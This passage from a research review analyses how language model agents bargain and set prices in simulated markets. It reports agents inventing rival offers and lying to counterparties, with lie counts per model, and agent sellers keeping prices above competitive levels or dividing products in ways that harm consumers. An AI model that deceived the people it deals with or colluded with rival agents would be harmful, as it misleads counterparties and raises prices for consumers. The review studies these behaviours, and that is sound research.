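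Partly for this reason, negotiations took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95% of the possible gain. After subtracting the cost of delay, they achieved only 66%, compared with 96% in equilibrium. In practice this delay might cost much less, because a round of messages between agents takes seconds.

Agents also have to find out what their own alternatives are worth. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave a seller three buyers in separate private chats, so each buyer was an alternative to the other two. One buyer could pay 40–55% of the list price, another 65–80% and the third 100–115%. The seller didn't know which was which, and all three opened with offers of 25–30%. The seller also had too few messages to bargain fully with all of them.

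In one example, the product cost the seller $18.75 and the three buyers could pay up to $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37. The seller could make at most $7.08 from the second buyer but as much as $19.62 from the third, so choosing the right buyer mattered more than haggling well. Yet Liu and colleagues found that general-purpose models tended to focus on the highest bid so far and did not investigate what the other buyers could pay.

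Training largely fixed this. The researchers rewarded a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, only for the profit it made, and no one told it to compare its alternatives. At first, it sold to the richest buyer about as often as chance would predict, and its deals captured about 7% of the difference between cost and list price. By the end of training, 97% of its deals were with the richest buyer and it captured about 68% of the difference. It had also begun to sound out more buyers before settling on one.

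A buyer can create alternatives by starting more negotiations. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) studies how many sellers a purchasing platform should approach at once, and what maximum price it should give its agents. More conversations make it more likely that a seller will accept a low price, but each one costs money, and two sellers may accept at nearly the same time. The platform decides how many sellers to approach before any agent starts negotiating.

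### Refusing deals worse than no deal

Recent models almost always refuse a deal worse than their outside option when the prompt states their limit as a number. In a third of the negotiations in *TERMS-Bench*, no price was within both sides' limits. The simulated counterparty never went beyond its own limit, so the agent could reach a deal in these negotiations only by accepting a price worse than its limit. Twelve of the 13 models never did this, and Qwen3.6-Plus did it once in 600 negotiations.

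Zhu and colleagues also found nearly perfect compliance with BATNAs, but they had selected most of their models partly for this ability. They first ran 232 models through the site purchase six times each and dropped the 83 that didn't walk away every time. They then dropped any model that accepted a deal no better than its BATNA in a trial job negotiation. The high compliance rates therefore don't describe language models in general, even those available in early 2026.

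Agents have more trouble with limits that they must calculate. In Liang and Xu's experiment, any contract that made a loss was worse than walking away. The prompt included an instruction to reject such contracts but no maximum or minimum payment, so each agent had to work out its own limit. For example, if a buyer with average demand of 80 units orders 80, the most it should pay is its expected revenue, which is about $4,560 if demand is normally distributed. This is less than 80 times $60 because some units may go unsold. The least the seller should accept is its cost, $2,400. The buyer's limit was harder to calculate than the seller's.

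The strongest models in the study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, never accepted a loss when negotiating with copies of themselves. Mid-tier models did so in 0.6% of negotiations, and the weakest tier in 19.2%. Of the 138 loss-making agreements that Liang and Xu classified, 109 involved a buyer paying more than its expected revenue and 29 involved a seller accepting less than its cost. The two worst models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, were the only ones that didn't reason at length before answering. They were also the oldest, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

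The form of the limit can greatly affect how GPT-4o-mini bargains. When it was given its limit in *TERMS-Bench*, it never accepted a bad deal, but it was so reluctant to agree that it also missed almost half of the good ones. When it was a buyer and had to calculate its limit, it accepted a loss in 33.9% of negotiations.

Arithmetic errors may also explain the few violations in *PieArena*. The four models that complied less than 99% of the time (GPT-4.1, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and ERNIE-4.5) were also the four that most often miscalculated the value of their own deals. GPT-4.1 calculated it correctly only 5.4% of the time. When price was the only term, so that there was little to add up, all 13 models complied at least 99% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the violations come from eagerness to close a deal, but miscalculation fits the pattern at least as well.

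### Bluffs about other offers

Agents sometimes lie about their alternatives. Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini invented a BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people. The models did this more often when the prompt left out the details of the house.

Zhu and colleagues measured lying more broadly. They gave GPT-5 each transcript along with both sides' private instructions and had it count false statements of fact. These included invented approvals from a boss, false claims about the speaker's own BATNA or budget, and misstated rules. Per 100 messages, GPT-5 counted about 40 lies from Gemini 3 Pro, 34 from GPT-5.2, 32 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11 from Grok 4. Its counts correlated fairly well with those of human annotators (0.76).

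Many models lied more when price was the only issue than when they negotiated several terms. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23 to 50 per 100 messages, and o4-mini's from 6 to 47. Zhu and colleagues think this is because arguments about price often rest on claims the other side can't check, such as quotes from elsewhere. The published rates don't show how often agents lied about other offers, because they count all lies together. Lying was associated with slightly better results. In deals with several terms, an increase of one standard deviation in how much more an agent lied than its counterparty was associated with a share of the pie about 1.9 percentage points larger.

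An agent needs some grasp of how alternatives create leverage to invent another offer. But people generally concede more in bargaining to a counterparty who can leave, and an agent can use this fact without knowing anything about the person it is dealing with.

Choosing a good figure for the bluff takes more knowledge. Suppose the colleague who wants the bicycle falsely claims that a neighbour will sell him a similar one for $160. The seller can get only $150 from the dealer, so she gains by matching the neighbour's price. If he claims $140, she does better selling to the dealer, and he may end up paying $220 in the shop. His best bluff is just above $150, and he can find that figure reliably only by estimating what the dealer would pay.

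An experiment could test for such an estimate by showing the agent what local dealers pay for bicycles and changing that figure between runs. An agent that considers the seller's alternatives should change the price it invents. If it claims the same discount every time, it has probably learned only that mentioning another offer helps. Claude Opus 5.5's false claim that it was already paying $1.00 per soda fits either explanation. The supplier's acceptance shows that the figure was low enough to help the agent and high enough for the supplier, but not how the agent chose it.

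## Pricing experiments with one or a few rival sellers

In most pricing experiments, sellers exchange no messages, so they cannot bluff about other offers. Each sees its rival's last price and chooses a new price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) introduced a design that later studies have copied. It put language model agents into the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is $1.47 and the price that maximizes joint profit is $1.92, and had them compete for 300 rounds.

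### One round, step by step

In each round, an agent receives a single prompt. It gives the agent the goal of maximising a seller's long-run profit, the cost of a unit ($1) and a price that no customer would exceed ($4.51). Below that comes a history of up to 100 rounds, with the agent's own price, sales and profit and the rival's price. The prompt leaves out the demand formula and the rival's profit, and it doesn't reveal that the rival is also a language model. (In some runs the researchers multiplied all amounts of money by 3.2 or 10. The prices given here undo that.)

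The model has no memory of earlier rounds, so the prompt also includes two files that the agent wrote in the previous round, one for plans and one for insights. The agent writes down its thoughts, rewrites both files and sets a price. The simulation then uses the logit demand formula to calculate how much each seller sells at those prices, and adds the results to the history. The researchers average each seller's prices over the last 50 rounds and compare the averages with the two benchmarks.

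In a test with one seller, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all 12 runs when it kept its files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every round.

In a sample history from Fish and colleagues, one agent opened at $1.50 and its rival at $3.75. By the ninth round both charged $1.80, and the agent earned $32.66. The demand formula implies that the agent would have earned about $36 in the next round by cutting its price to $1.61, if the rival had stayed at $1.80. An agent that keeps charging $1.80 gives up that gain, perhaps because it expects the rival to retaliate or because it hasn't thought about the rival at all.

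### How the wording of the prompt changed prices

The main experiment used GPT-4 in late 2023 and early 2024, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. A "profit prompt" told agents to explore different strategies but avoid undermining profitability. An "undercutting prompt" encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and reminded agents that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales.

Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged $1.69 with the undercutting prompt and were much higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above $1.92. With the profit prompt, the two sellers together earned almost as much as a single firm would have. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with that prompt whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, the agents said yes 20 times out of 20, so the reminder in the undercutting prompt changed how agents used a fact they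 already knew.

The researchers also had agents with different prompts compete against each other. The agent with the profit prompt charged more than its rival and earned less, but it charged less than it did against an agent with the same prompt. It had evidently adjusted to the lower-priced rival, though not enough to match that rival's profit.

Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random and when one seller had a better product. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. The average price was $1.79 and the median was $1.72.

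### Why a high price is ambiguous

GPT-5.2's average price is almost exactly the $1.80 that two sellers would charge if each believed it was alone in the market. This is probably a coincidence, since its average profit was well below what two such sellers would earn. But it shows why we can't tell from an agent's price alone whether it has considered its rival.

Sellers can reach $1.92 without considering each other. If each seller watches only its own profit, but the two happen to raise and lower their prices together, each finds that its profit peaks at $1.92, the most profitable price for two sellers who always charge the same. Two copies of one model, starting from the same prompt, might well change their prices together.

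High prices between two copies of a program don't prove that either anticipates the other. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with UCB, a standard learning algorithm that keeps a running average of the profit from each price and favours prices it has tried less often. UCB has no representation of a rival, yet when two copies competed to sell identical goods, their prices were still near the maximum after ten million rounds. This outcome was unusual, since 25 of the 28 pairings of standard algorithms ended near the competitive price.

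### What the agents wrote

If agents keep prices high to avoid retaliation, their plans might mention price wars. Fish and colleagues split GPT-4's plans into 88,419 sentences and found that only 239 mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% of those came from agents with the profit prompt.

To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers returned to an early round of a finished run. They replaced the agent's plans with a warning about price wars, erased its insights and asked for a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 4 cents. When they inserted a plan to undercut the rival instead, prices fell by 4 cents. Erasing the insights can't explain both changes, so the plans must have had some influence, but the effect is small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and joint-profit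 prices.

Agents also do not always follow their plans. In the sample history, the agent planned to price $0.25 to $0.50 below its competitor, but in the same reply it set a price only $0.05 below the competitor's last one.

Another result fits poorly with the idea that agents carefully weigh future retaliation. Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. This should weaken the threat of a price war, and Calvano and colleagues' algorithms did collude far less when they gave much less weight to the future. But GPT-4's average price stayed at $1.69, and its plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Fish and colleagues didn't tell agents how strongly to prefer earlier profit, so an agent could reasonably have made only a small adjustment, but it is hard to explain as a calculation why the agents mentioned price wars more often.

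### The reply to a price cut

An agent that ignores its rival should not respond to the rival's price cuts. Fish and colleagues found that agents given the profit prompt typically cut their price by 1 cent in the round after a rival cut its price by 10 cents. Agents also tended to stay near their own previous price, so these estimates imply that a lasting 10-cent cut by the rival would eventually lower the agent's price by about 2 cents. The response was much weaker with the undercutting prompt.

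Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with a strategy of rewards and punishments. But a seller choosing only the best price for the next round would also respond to a lasting 10-cent cut, lowering its own price by about 4 cents. A seller trying to punish its rival would cut further. An agent that never looked at the rival's price might also cut its own when its sales fell. The response is evidence that the rival's price affected the agent, directly or through sales, but only weak evidence of deliberate punishment. Calvano and colleagues had a stronger test because they forced one seller to cut its price and observed how the other responded, whereas Fish and colleagues relied on cuts that the agents chose to make.

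### Rivals that stand still and rivals that follow

Another way to separate the explanations is to keep the agent the same and change its rival. Bichler and colleagues did this with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, using the profit prompt and the same two-seller market. Some rivals were standard learning algorithms, one rival always charged roughly the joint-profit price, and another always charged slightly less than the agent's previous price.

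The table shows their results converted to dollars. The last column, calculated from the demand formula, shows the price that would earn the agent the most in one round if the rival kept charging its average price.

| Rival | Runs | Agent's price | Rival's price | Best price for one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed high price | 3 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 1.67 |
| PPO (learning algorithm) | 2 | 1.57 | 1.67 | 1.56 |
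| UCB (learning algorithm) | 2 | 1.56 | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Exp3 (learning algorithm) | 3 | 1.64 | 1.68 | 1.56 |
| Regret matching, learns from own profit | 2 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.58 |
| Regret matching, uses rival's price | 5 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| Undercuts the agent's last price | 2 | 1.94 | 1.91 | 1.66 |
| Copy of the agent | 3 | 1.97 | 1.88 | 1.65 |

An agent that priced as if it had no rivals would have charged about $1.80 in every row. When the rival's price was fixed high, this agent undercut it by almost exactly the most profitable amount. When the rival followed the agent's price, the agent stayed high. That also makes sense, because a cut to $1.66 would have raised its profit for one round, and then the rival would have gone even lower.

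Trial and error could produce much of this pattern, because the most profitable price depends on the rival. There were also few runs, and against two of the learning algorithms the agent ended up charging well above the best price for a single round. But the results rule out the simplest form of neglect, in which the agent sets its price as if it were the only seller.

### High prices that steer a rival

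Bichler and colleagues also used a market with tougher competition, where the goods are identical and every customer buys the cheapest. The agents saw a unit cost of €2.00 and a maximum price of €7.20. With two sellers, the competitive price is between €2.00 and €2.52.

In one run, the rival followed a simple rule, raising its price after a sale and lowering it after a round without one. From the third round, the agent matched the rival's price. Sellers with equal prices split the customers, so the rival kept making sales and raising its price, and both prices reached €7.20 by round 21.

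Another rival always undercut the agent's last price. Every five rounds the agent raised its price back to €7.20, which led the rival to raise its price too, and then lowered its price ahead of the rival to take the customers. It earned 84% of the two sellers' combined profit. An agent concerned only with the next sale would have no reason to raise its price to a level its rival was certain to beat. This run is among the best evidence that a language model agent can use its own price to influence a rival's.

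The same tactic failed against a more capable opponent, a learning algorithm called coin betting, which uses its rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. The algorithm stayed just below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the profit. The agent took about 200 rounds to abandon its high prices. Each of these results comes from a single run.

### Beating a rival without a picture of it

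Bichler and colleagues gave a second agent, also based on Gemini 3 Flash, much less information. Every 25 rounds, it received a summary of its own sales and profit at each price and chose how often to use each price in the next 25. It never saw the rival's prices. Over 2,000 rounds, it still earned 71–72% of the combined profit against each of four learning algorithms, mostly by charging less than they did. The study ran each pairing ten times.

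The researchers then wrote a simple program to imitate this agent. The program mostly keeps its recent prices, shifts towards those that have been profitable lately, and tries a few that are slightly higher. It does not estimate what the rival will do. When it replaced the agent in runs that the researchers had not used to fit it, its final prices differed from the agent's by only €0.40 on average.

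An agent can therefore beat a rival by searching for profitable prices faster, without modelling the rival. Profit earned against a competitor is better evidence of such modelling than profit earned alone, but it doesn't establish it.

When each agent competed with a copy of itself in the market for identical goods, prices averaged about €6.44 for agents with the full history and about €2.26 for those with summaries.

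### Hiding the rival's prices

To find out which differences mattered, Bichler and colleagues reused the market with benchmarks of $1.47 and $1.92 and changed one part of the agents' information at a time. They also searched the agents' notes for language about the rival, such as mentions of retaliation, price wars or undercutting.

| What the agents saw | Average price | Notes with language about the rival |
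|---|---|---|
| Full history, rival's prices shown | $1.91 | 98% |
| Full history, rival's prices hidden | $1.73 | 45% |
| Summary, rival's prices shown | $1.71 | 82% |
| Summary, rival's prices hidden, prices chosen from a list | $1.63 | 6% |

Prices fell by an average of 18 cents when agents could not see the rival's prices. Hiding them would have made no difference if the high prices had come from ignoring the rival. But results varied widely across the five runs, and in at least one, prices stayed about as high as before. When agents had the full history, choosing prices from a list did not lower them.

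Giving agents a summary of past prices instead of the full history lowered their prices about as much as hiding the rival's prices did. Most of the agents' notes still discussed the rival, which suggests that writing about a rival is not enough to keep prices high. The summary gave the rival's average price alongside each of the agent's own prices, but not the order in which the two sellers had moved. Without that order, an agent can't easily see that its price cut led to one by the rival. Prices stayed high when agents saw a full history of only five rounds, which suggests that the order of events mattered more than the length of the record.

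### Unequal agents and larger markets

Sellers in a real market may use agents with different designs. In the market for identical goods, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that had the full history with one that received a summary every round that included its rival's prices. For the last 100 rounds, the first agent charged the maximum price of €7.20. The second charged the same price two thirds of the time and one step less otherwise, which earned it 66% of the combined profit.

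During those 100 rounds, the first agent behaved as it would have if it were ignoring its rival. It may have tolerated the undercutting to avoid a price war, or it may have stopped paying attention. When the second agent couldn't see its rival's prices, the first agent did respond. It periodically cut its price to win back customers, then raised it again. The second agent still earned 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds.

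Adding sellers did not reliably lower prices. Three agents with full histories went through cycles of undercutting and sudden increases, while four settled at the maximum price from round 74. Three-seller markets that mixed the two designs ended near the competitive price. These are also single runs, so they can't show how the number of sellers affects prices in general. Long running times help explain why samples are small. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a game of 1,000 rounds took 48 to 72 hours on average.

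### When a rival is replaced

An agent that has learned how one rival behaves should have to adjust when another replaces it. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) includes a small test of this with GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, in Fish and colleagues' market. In three of five markets, both sellers settled at prices from roughly $1.70 to $2.31. The researchers then continued each of these markets for ten rounds in three ways.

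Both prices stayed in that range in all 30 rounds with the original sellers, in 9 of 30 with one new agent, and in 1 of 30 with two new agents. Prices left the range by rising, not through renewed competition, because the new agents opened near the maximum price in their prompt, far above the joint-profit price.

The opening prices may have been high because the profit prompt never mentions a competitor. Only the market history shows that one exists, so an agent without a history would have no reason to think it had a rival. The test shows that the stable prices depended on what the original agents had seen or written, but it doesn't show how an established seller responds when a third seller enters or its only rival closes. An agent that accounts for its rival should lower its price if a third seller enters, and move towards $1.80, the best price for a single seller, if its only rival closes.

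### Dividing up the products

Sellers with several products can avoid competing by dividing the products between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) tested whether language model agents would do this when running two firms that could each make two goods. Each firm chose how much of each good to make, and the price of a good was 100 minus half its total quantity. In the main version, each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. The agents saw the last 15 rounds and kept notes, but could not communicate.

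In theory, each firm earns about 1,444 a round if both compete in both goods, and 1,800 if each makes only its cheaper good, as a monopolist. Lin and colleagues describe a GPT-4.1 run in which the firms divided the goods completely and consumers gained only 73% as much as they would have under competition. Many of the six models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, could divide the market, but only a few restricted output enough to harm consumers.

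No firm returned to a market it had left. Returning would have earned it up to 200 in the first round, so Lin and colleagues infer that the agents expected retaliation. But each firm may simply have specialised in its cheaper good and never reconsidered the other. GPT-4.1 divided the market even when the costs were 49 and 50, a difference that would give the cheaper firm only about 51% of sales under competition. The cost advantage alone doesn't justify a complete split, but each agent could still have used it to choose which good to concentrate on.

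A better test would make one firm stop producing its good after the split. The other firm should then enter that market if fear of retaliation had kept it out. If it still stays out, it has probably stopped considering that market.

### What the prompt gives away

All of these experiments make the rival easy to notice. In Fish and colleagues' design, the words "Competitor's price" appear up to 100 times in the history, next to the exact figure. The undercutting prompt also explains what a lower price will do. Even when Bichler and colleagues hid the rival's prices, they told agents not to communicate with competitors, which revealed that there were some.

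The standard design therefore handles the first two of the four steps from a fact to a decision. It reveals the alternative to the agent and shows it again before every decision. The agent only has to work out how the rival affects its customers and change its price. It also has no other tasks to distract it, whereas a shop agent might hear about a competitor once, between a delivery problem and a refund request.

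The only substitutes in these experiments are rival sellers' products. The demand formula allows customers to buy nothing, but the prompt never describes what they do instead. An agent could do well in all of these markets and still overlook a free alternative, for example by charging $3.00 for a drink next to a fridge of free ones.

A small change to the design would test whether agents discover competitors for themselves. The researchers could remove any mention of the rival from the prompt and the history, and give the agent a tool to look up other sellers' prices. They could then record whether the agent used the tool before setting its first price, after its sales fell, or never.

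## Simulated markets with many buyers and sellers

In the two-seller experiments, the prompt showed the agent its only rival's price every round. In a larger market, the agent's alternatives are whatever the other traders offer. These offers change as trading goes on, so the agent has to judge whether a better deal is likely to come along.

### Trading in a double auction

Most large stock exchanges use a *double auction*. Buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an ask. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith found that people in such a market soon trade close to the price that theory predicts, although none of them knows that price. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated his experiment with language model agents.

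The market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The most each buyer would pay ranged from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25, as did the least each seller would accept. At a price of $2.50, eight sellers would want to sell but only four buyers would want to buy, so the sellers without a customer would ask for less. At $2.00, six sellers and six buyers would want to trade. Theory therefore predicts six trades at $2.00, with a total gain of $7.50 per round.

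Each agent received its own reservation price, the number of traders, the best current bid and ask, and the history of offers. A program repeatedly picked an agent at random and gave it the option of making an offer. A buyer could accept the best ask or post a bid higher than the best bid so far, and any lower bid had no effect. An agent could trade at most once per round, and a round lasted up to 300 turns.

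The table compares the first and last of five rounds, averaged over ten runs for each model. Price error is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price error | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | $2.33 → $2.13 | 27.6% → 11.7% | 79% → 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | $1.94 → $2.24 | 24.7% → 28.1% | 83% → 72% |
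| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 47% → 67% |
| People (Smith) | 5 → 6 | $1.80 → $2.03 | 11.8% → 3.5% | not given |

Only the smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, moved steadily towards the predicted price, and after five rounds its price error was about as large as that of Smith's human traders in their first round. GPT-5.4's average price in the first round was exactly $2.00, but its traders achieved less than half of the possible gain because few of them traded.

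### Why so few orders led to trades

Most agents improved on the best offer by a single cent. If the best bid and the best ask are a dollar apart, closing the gap this way takes 100 turns, a third of the round. GPT-5.4 usually waited until the gap had almost vanished before it accepted an offer, and many rounds ended before that happened. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted offers when the gap was still about $0.50.

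An agent that beats the best offer by a cent has noticed its closest rival's current price. But it may not have considered that the rival can do the same on its next turn, or that another trader may take the deal while it waits. A buyer with a limit of $3.25 gains $1.15 by accepting an ask of $2.10, and it risks all of that by holding out for $2.09. Agents were told that a cap on orders could end a round, but not how large the cap was, so some delay in the first round is excusable. By the fourth round the agents had seen three rounds end, but GPT-5.4's traders made fewer trades than in any earlier round, 2.2 on average.

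Struski and colleagues also calculated how often orders led to a trade at each reservation price. In theory, a buyer with a reservation price of $3.25 should nearly always trade and one with a reservation price of $0.75 never should. With GPT-5.4 mini, the results also depended heavily on whether the agent was buying or selling. Sellers posted about three times as many orders as buyers but started about as many trades, so their orders led to trades much less often. Over 90% of the sellers' improvements were one-cent steps, while nearly 40% of the buyers' were larger than $0.25. The two sides had mirror-image reservation prices, so the market's design does not explain these differences.

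GPT-5.4 made a different mistake at the start of trading. Once one side had made an opening offer, the first trader on the other side almost always offered its own reservation price, so it would gain nothing if someone accepted. A buyer with 11 possible sellers has little reason to concede so much before trying a lower bid.

These results measure missed trades directly but only suggest that agents overlooked the other traders. Struski and colleagues could read the reasoning of one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used words such as "strategic" and "competitive" more often when making small improvements, and words such as "secure" and "guarantee" more often when accepting an offer. This fits an agent that first considers profit and later considers the risk of not trading, but it doesn't show whether the agent was thinking about any particular trader.

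Convergence would not have shown that the agents understood each other, either. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that bid at random but never at a loss, achieved nearly as much of the possible gain as people did. Random traders often make generous offers by accident, so they don't get stuck a few cents apart. Traders need very little ability to do well in a double auction, but GPT-5.4 still did badly in it.

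Other trading rules may suit language models better. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading models played the same multiplayer bargaining games, and the models gained about as much in total as the people.

### Competing with sealed offers

A seller in a double auction sees its rivals' best offer before it acts. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested sellers without that advantage. In their market, called Bazaar, four sellers make simultaneous offers to each of 24 customers for about 80 rounds. An offer consists of a price and a product with three attributes, each at one of five levels. The customers value the attributes differently and don't reveal their preferences. After each sale, every seller sees the winning product and its price, but not the losing offers.

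A language model agent runs one of the sellers, and simple programs run the other three. Each program specialises in one attribute, which it can supply cheaply. It raises its price to a customer after winning and lowers it after losing, down to $1 above cost.

Suppose a customer values the top level of each attribute at $13. A specialist can supply its own attribute at that level for $74.80, and it opens at $77.80. The agent can't compete on that product, which would cost it $79 to supply. But the agent can supply all three attributes at the top level for $97, and the customer values that product at $26 more than the specialist's. The agent can therefore charge nearly $103.80 and still win the sale, for a profit of about $6.80.

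*Regret* is the difference between what a seller earned and what it could have earned had it known the customer's preferences and its rivals' offers. If the agent charges $100 for the full product, it wins $3 and has $3.80 of regret from underpricing. If it offers the single-attribute product and loses, it has $6.80 of regret from a lost sale. These are some of the totals over a whole game:

| Seller | Profit | Customers won | Regret from lost sales | Regret from underpricing |
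|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, very high effort | $2,976 | 68% | $2,678 | $3,628 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,614 | 78% | $1,565 | $4,264 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | 76% | $1,570 | $5,058 |
| GPT-5.4, no extended reasoning | $266 | 36% | $7,703 | $3,054 |

Opus 4.6 earned the most of any agent, but only 32% of what a seller with perfect knowledge could have earned. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 find products that customers wanted, but the model then charged too little for them.

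Ahmed and colleagues also ran two standard learning algorithms. The better one, Thompson Sampling, tracks how often each attribute level and profit margin has won with each customer, and favours those that have won more. It earned $1,426, more than 9 of the 21 model configurations. It doesn't use rivals' offers, and it learns only from wins and losses, so it doesn't optimise for profit. The agents that earned less can't have made much use of what they saw of their rivals.

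A large regret from underpricing is weaker evidence that an agent ignored its rivals. Some regret is unavoidable because a seller that wins never sees the second-best offer. It can find out how much more it could have charged only by raising its price until it loses.

Agents charged more when their rivals were weak. This was measured in two shorter tests with three runs each. In the first, specialists had the advantage with two thirds of the customers, and in the second, the agent had the advantage with all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro made $1.73 per sale in the first test and $6.59 in the second, while GPT-5.4 made $1.28 and $2.50. Customers in the second test also valued good products more, so the difference isn't entirely due to weaker rivals.

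### Misreading a lost customer

Between rounds 31 and 40 in Bazaar, half of the customers each swapped their preferences for two attributes without notice. An agent that suddenly loses a regular customer has to work out whether the customer's preferences have changed or a rival has made a better offer.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 misjudged why it was losing a customer. It had won that customer in 30 of 34 rounds with the same kind of product, which it called "my permanently locked-in optimal strategy". When the customer's preferences changed, the agent cut its price by $1. After five losses, it decided that its competitors must have lower base costs. In fact, all four sellers had the same base cost, and the specialists' advantage was cheaper attributes, which they had had from the start. The agent went back to its old product at the lowest possible price and lost the customer in all 35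 remaining rounds.

GPT-5.3 understood its rivals better but gained little from this. It correctly reasoned that it couldn't match the specialists' prices on their own attributes. Yet it kept offering one customer a single attribute at a time, and in five runs it never tried the combination that would have won.

These notes are more direct evidence than the profits because they show what an agent believed about its rivals when it chose an offer, but they are selected examples. Across the study, models that learned fastest before the change often adapted worst. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 ended 19 percentage points below their earlier peaks with the affected customers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 3 points above its own.

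### Competing for stock and customers

A shop also competes with other shops for supplies. In *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents, each based on a different model, ran retailers in the same market. In each of six periods, the agents bid for 1,000 units of eight products, and the highest bidders paid what they bid. Each agent then set its prices and wrote a slogan. Buyers were more likely to consider a retailer whose slogan matched their interests, and bought from the cheapest retailer they considered that had stock. A retailer went bankrupt if its funds fell below zero.

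Bankruptcy mattered little. Every agent started with 22,500 units of money, and the worst average result was a loss of 58. Instead, agents gradually became inactive, and only about 40% were still active by the end. Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 26,104, while half of the models made less than 1,500. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Agents' profit was strongly correlated with the share of demand they could meet (0.88), though part of this correlation is automatic, since an agent can't sell what it doesn't have in stock. Profit was only weakly correlated with how well agents' slogans matched buyers' interests (0.16).

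To buy stock cheaply in this kind of auction, an agent should need to think about the other bidders, because it gets nothing if it bids too little and wastes money if it bids too much. Zheng and colleagues scored bids by multiplying the share of requested units that an agent won by the ratio of the supplier's minimum price to the price paid. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79, so it must have won at least 79% of what it asked for and paid at most 27% above the minimum. In one example, it bid one unit of money above the minimum for each of three products. This would beat any rival that bid exactly the minimum, so it could reflect a good guess about the other bids, but an agent that only wanted to spend as little as possible might bid the same.

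Cost control alone doesn't explain the ranking either. OpenAI's o3 met almost twice as much of its demand as Gemini 2.5 Pro did but made about a third of the profit, because it earned less on each sale. The study shows that buying stock and pricing it well both mattered, but not whether the best agents managed this by anticipating their rivals.

Some agents started with cost-plus prices. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, once priced five products at 1.5 times the supplier's minimum price. Over the whole game, its profit was 16% of revenue, which implies an average markup of only about 19% over what it paid. It must have lowered its markup or paid suppliers well above their minimum prices, and competition could have caused either.

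The agents noticed each other's slogans, which were varied at first and very similar by the final period. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to imitation. Copying a rival's slogan gives customers no reason to prefer the retailer that copied it, and a retailer could have stood out by appealing to one group of buyers instead.

### Buyers that take the first offer

In Bazaar and Market-Bench, customers follow fixed rules and always pick the best offer they consider, which language model agents may not do. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) introduces Microsoft's simulated market of the same name, in which language model agents act as both buyers and sellers. In its larger version, 100 buyer agents look for a meal or a contractor among 300 businesses, and each business has its own agent.

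A buyer agent starts with a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It can search for businesses, message them about prices and facilities, and pay for one of the offers they send. Its instructions are to find the cheapest offer that meets every requirement.

When three businesses made offers, buyer agents accepted the first one to arrive 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, accepting the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13% of the time. A business's position in the search results affected the leading models' choices much less than the order of offers did.

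This directly measures whether agents waited for other offers, but not how much, if anything, they lost by not waiting. The related test of search position used three identical businesses, so if their offers were also identical, a buyer lost nothing by taking the first. In another experiment, buyer agents received the three businesses that best matched their request, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved close to the best possible result for their customers.

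That result is weak evidence of how agents respond to price, however, because an agent can score well by getting the requirements right and hardly comparing prices. In the simulation, a suitable meal is worth twice the average price of its dishes. If the average is $20, a customer gains $20 from a suitable meal at that price and only $2 more by finding it 10% cheaper. A meal without the required outdoor seating is worth nothing, so the customer loses the whole $20.

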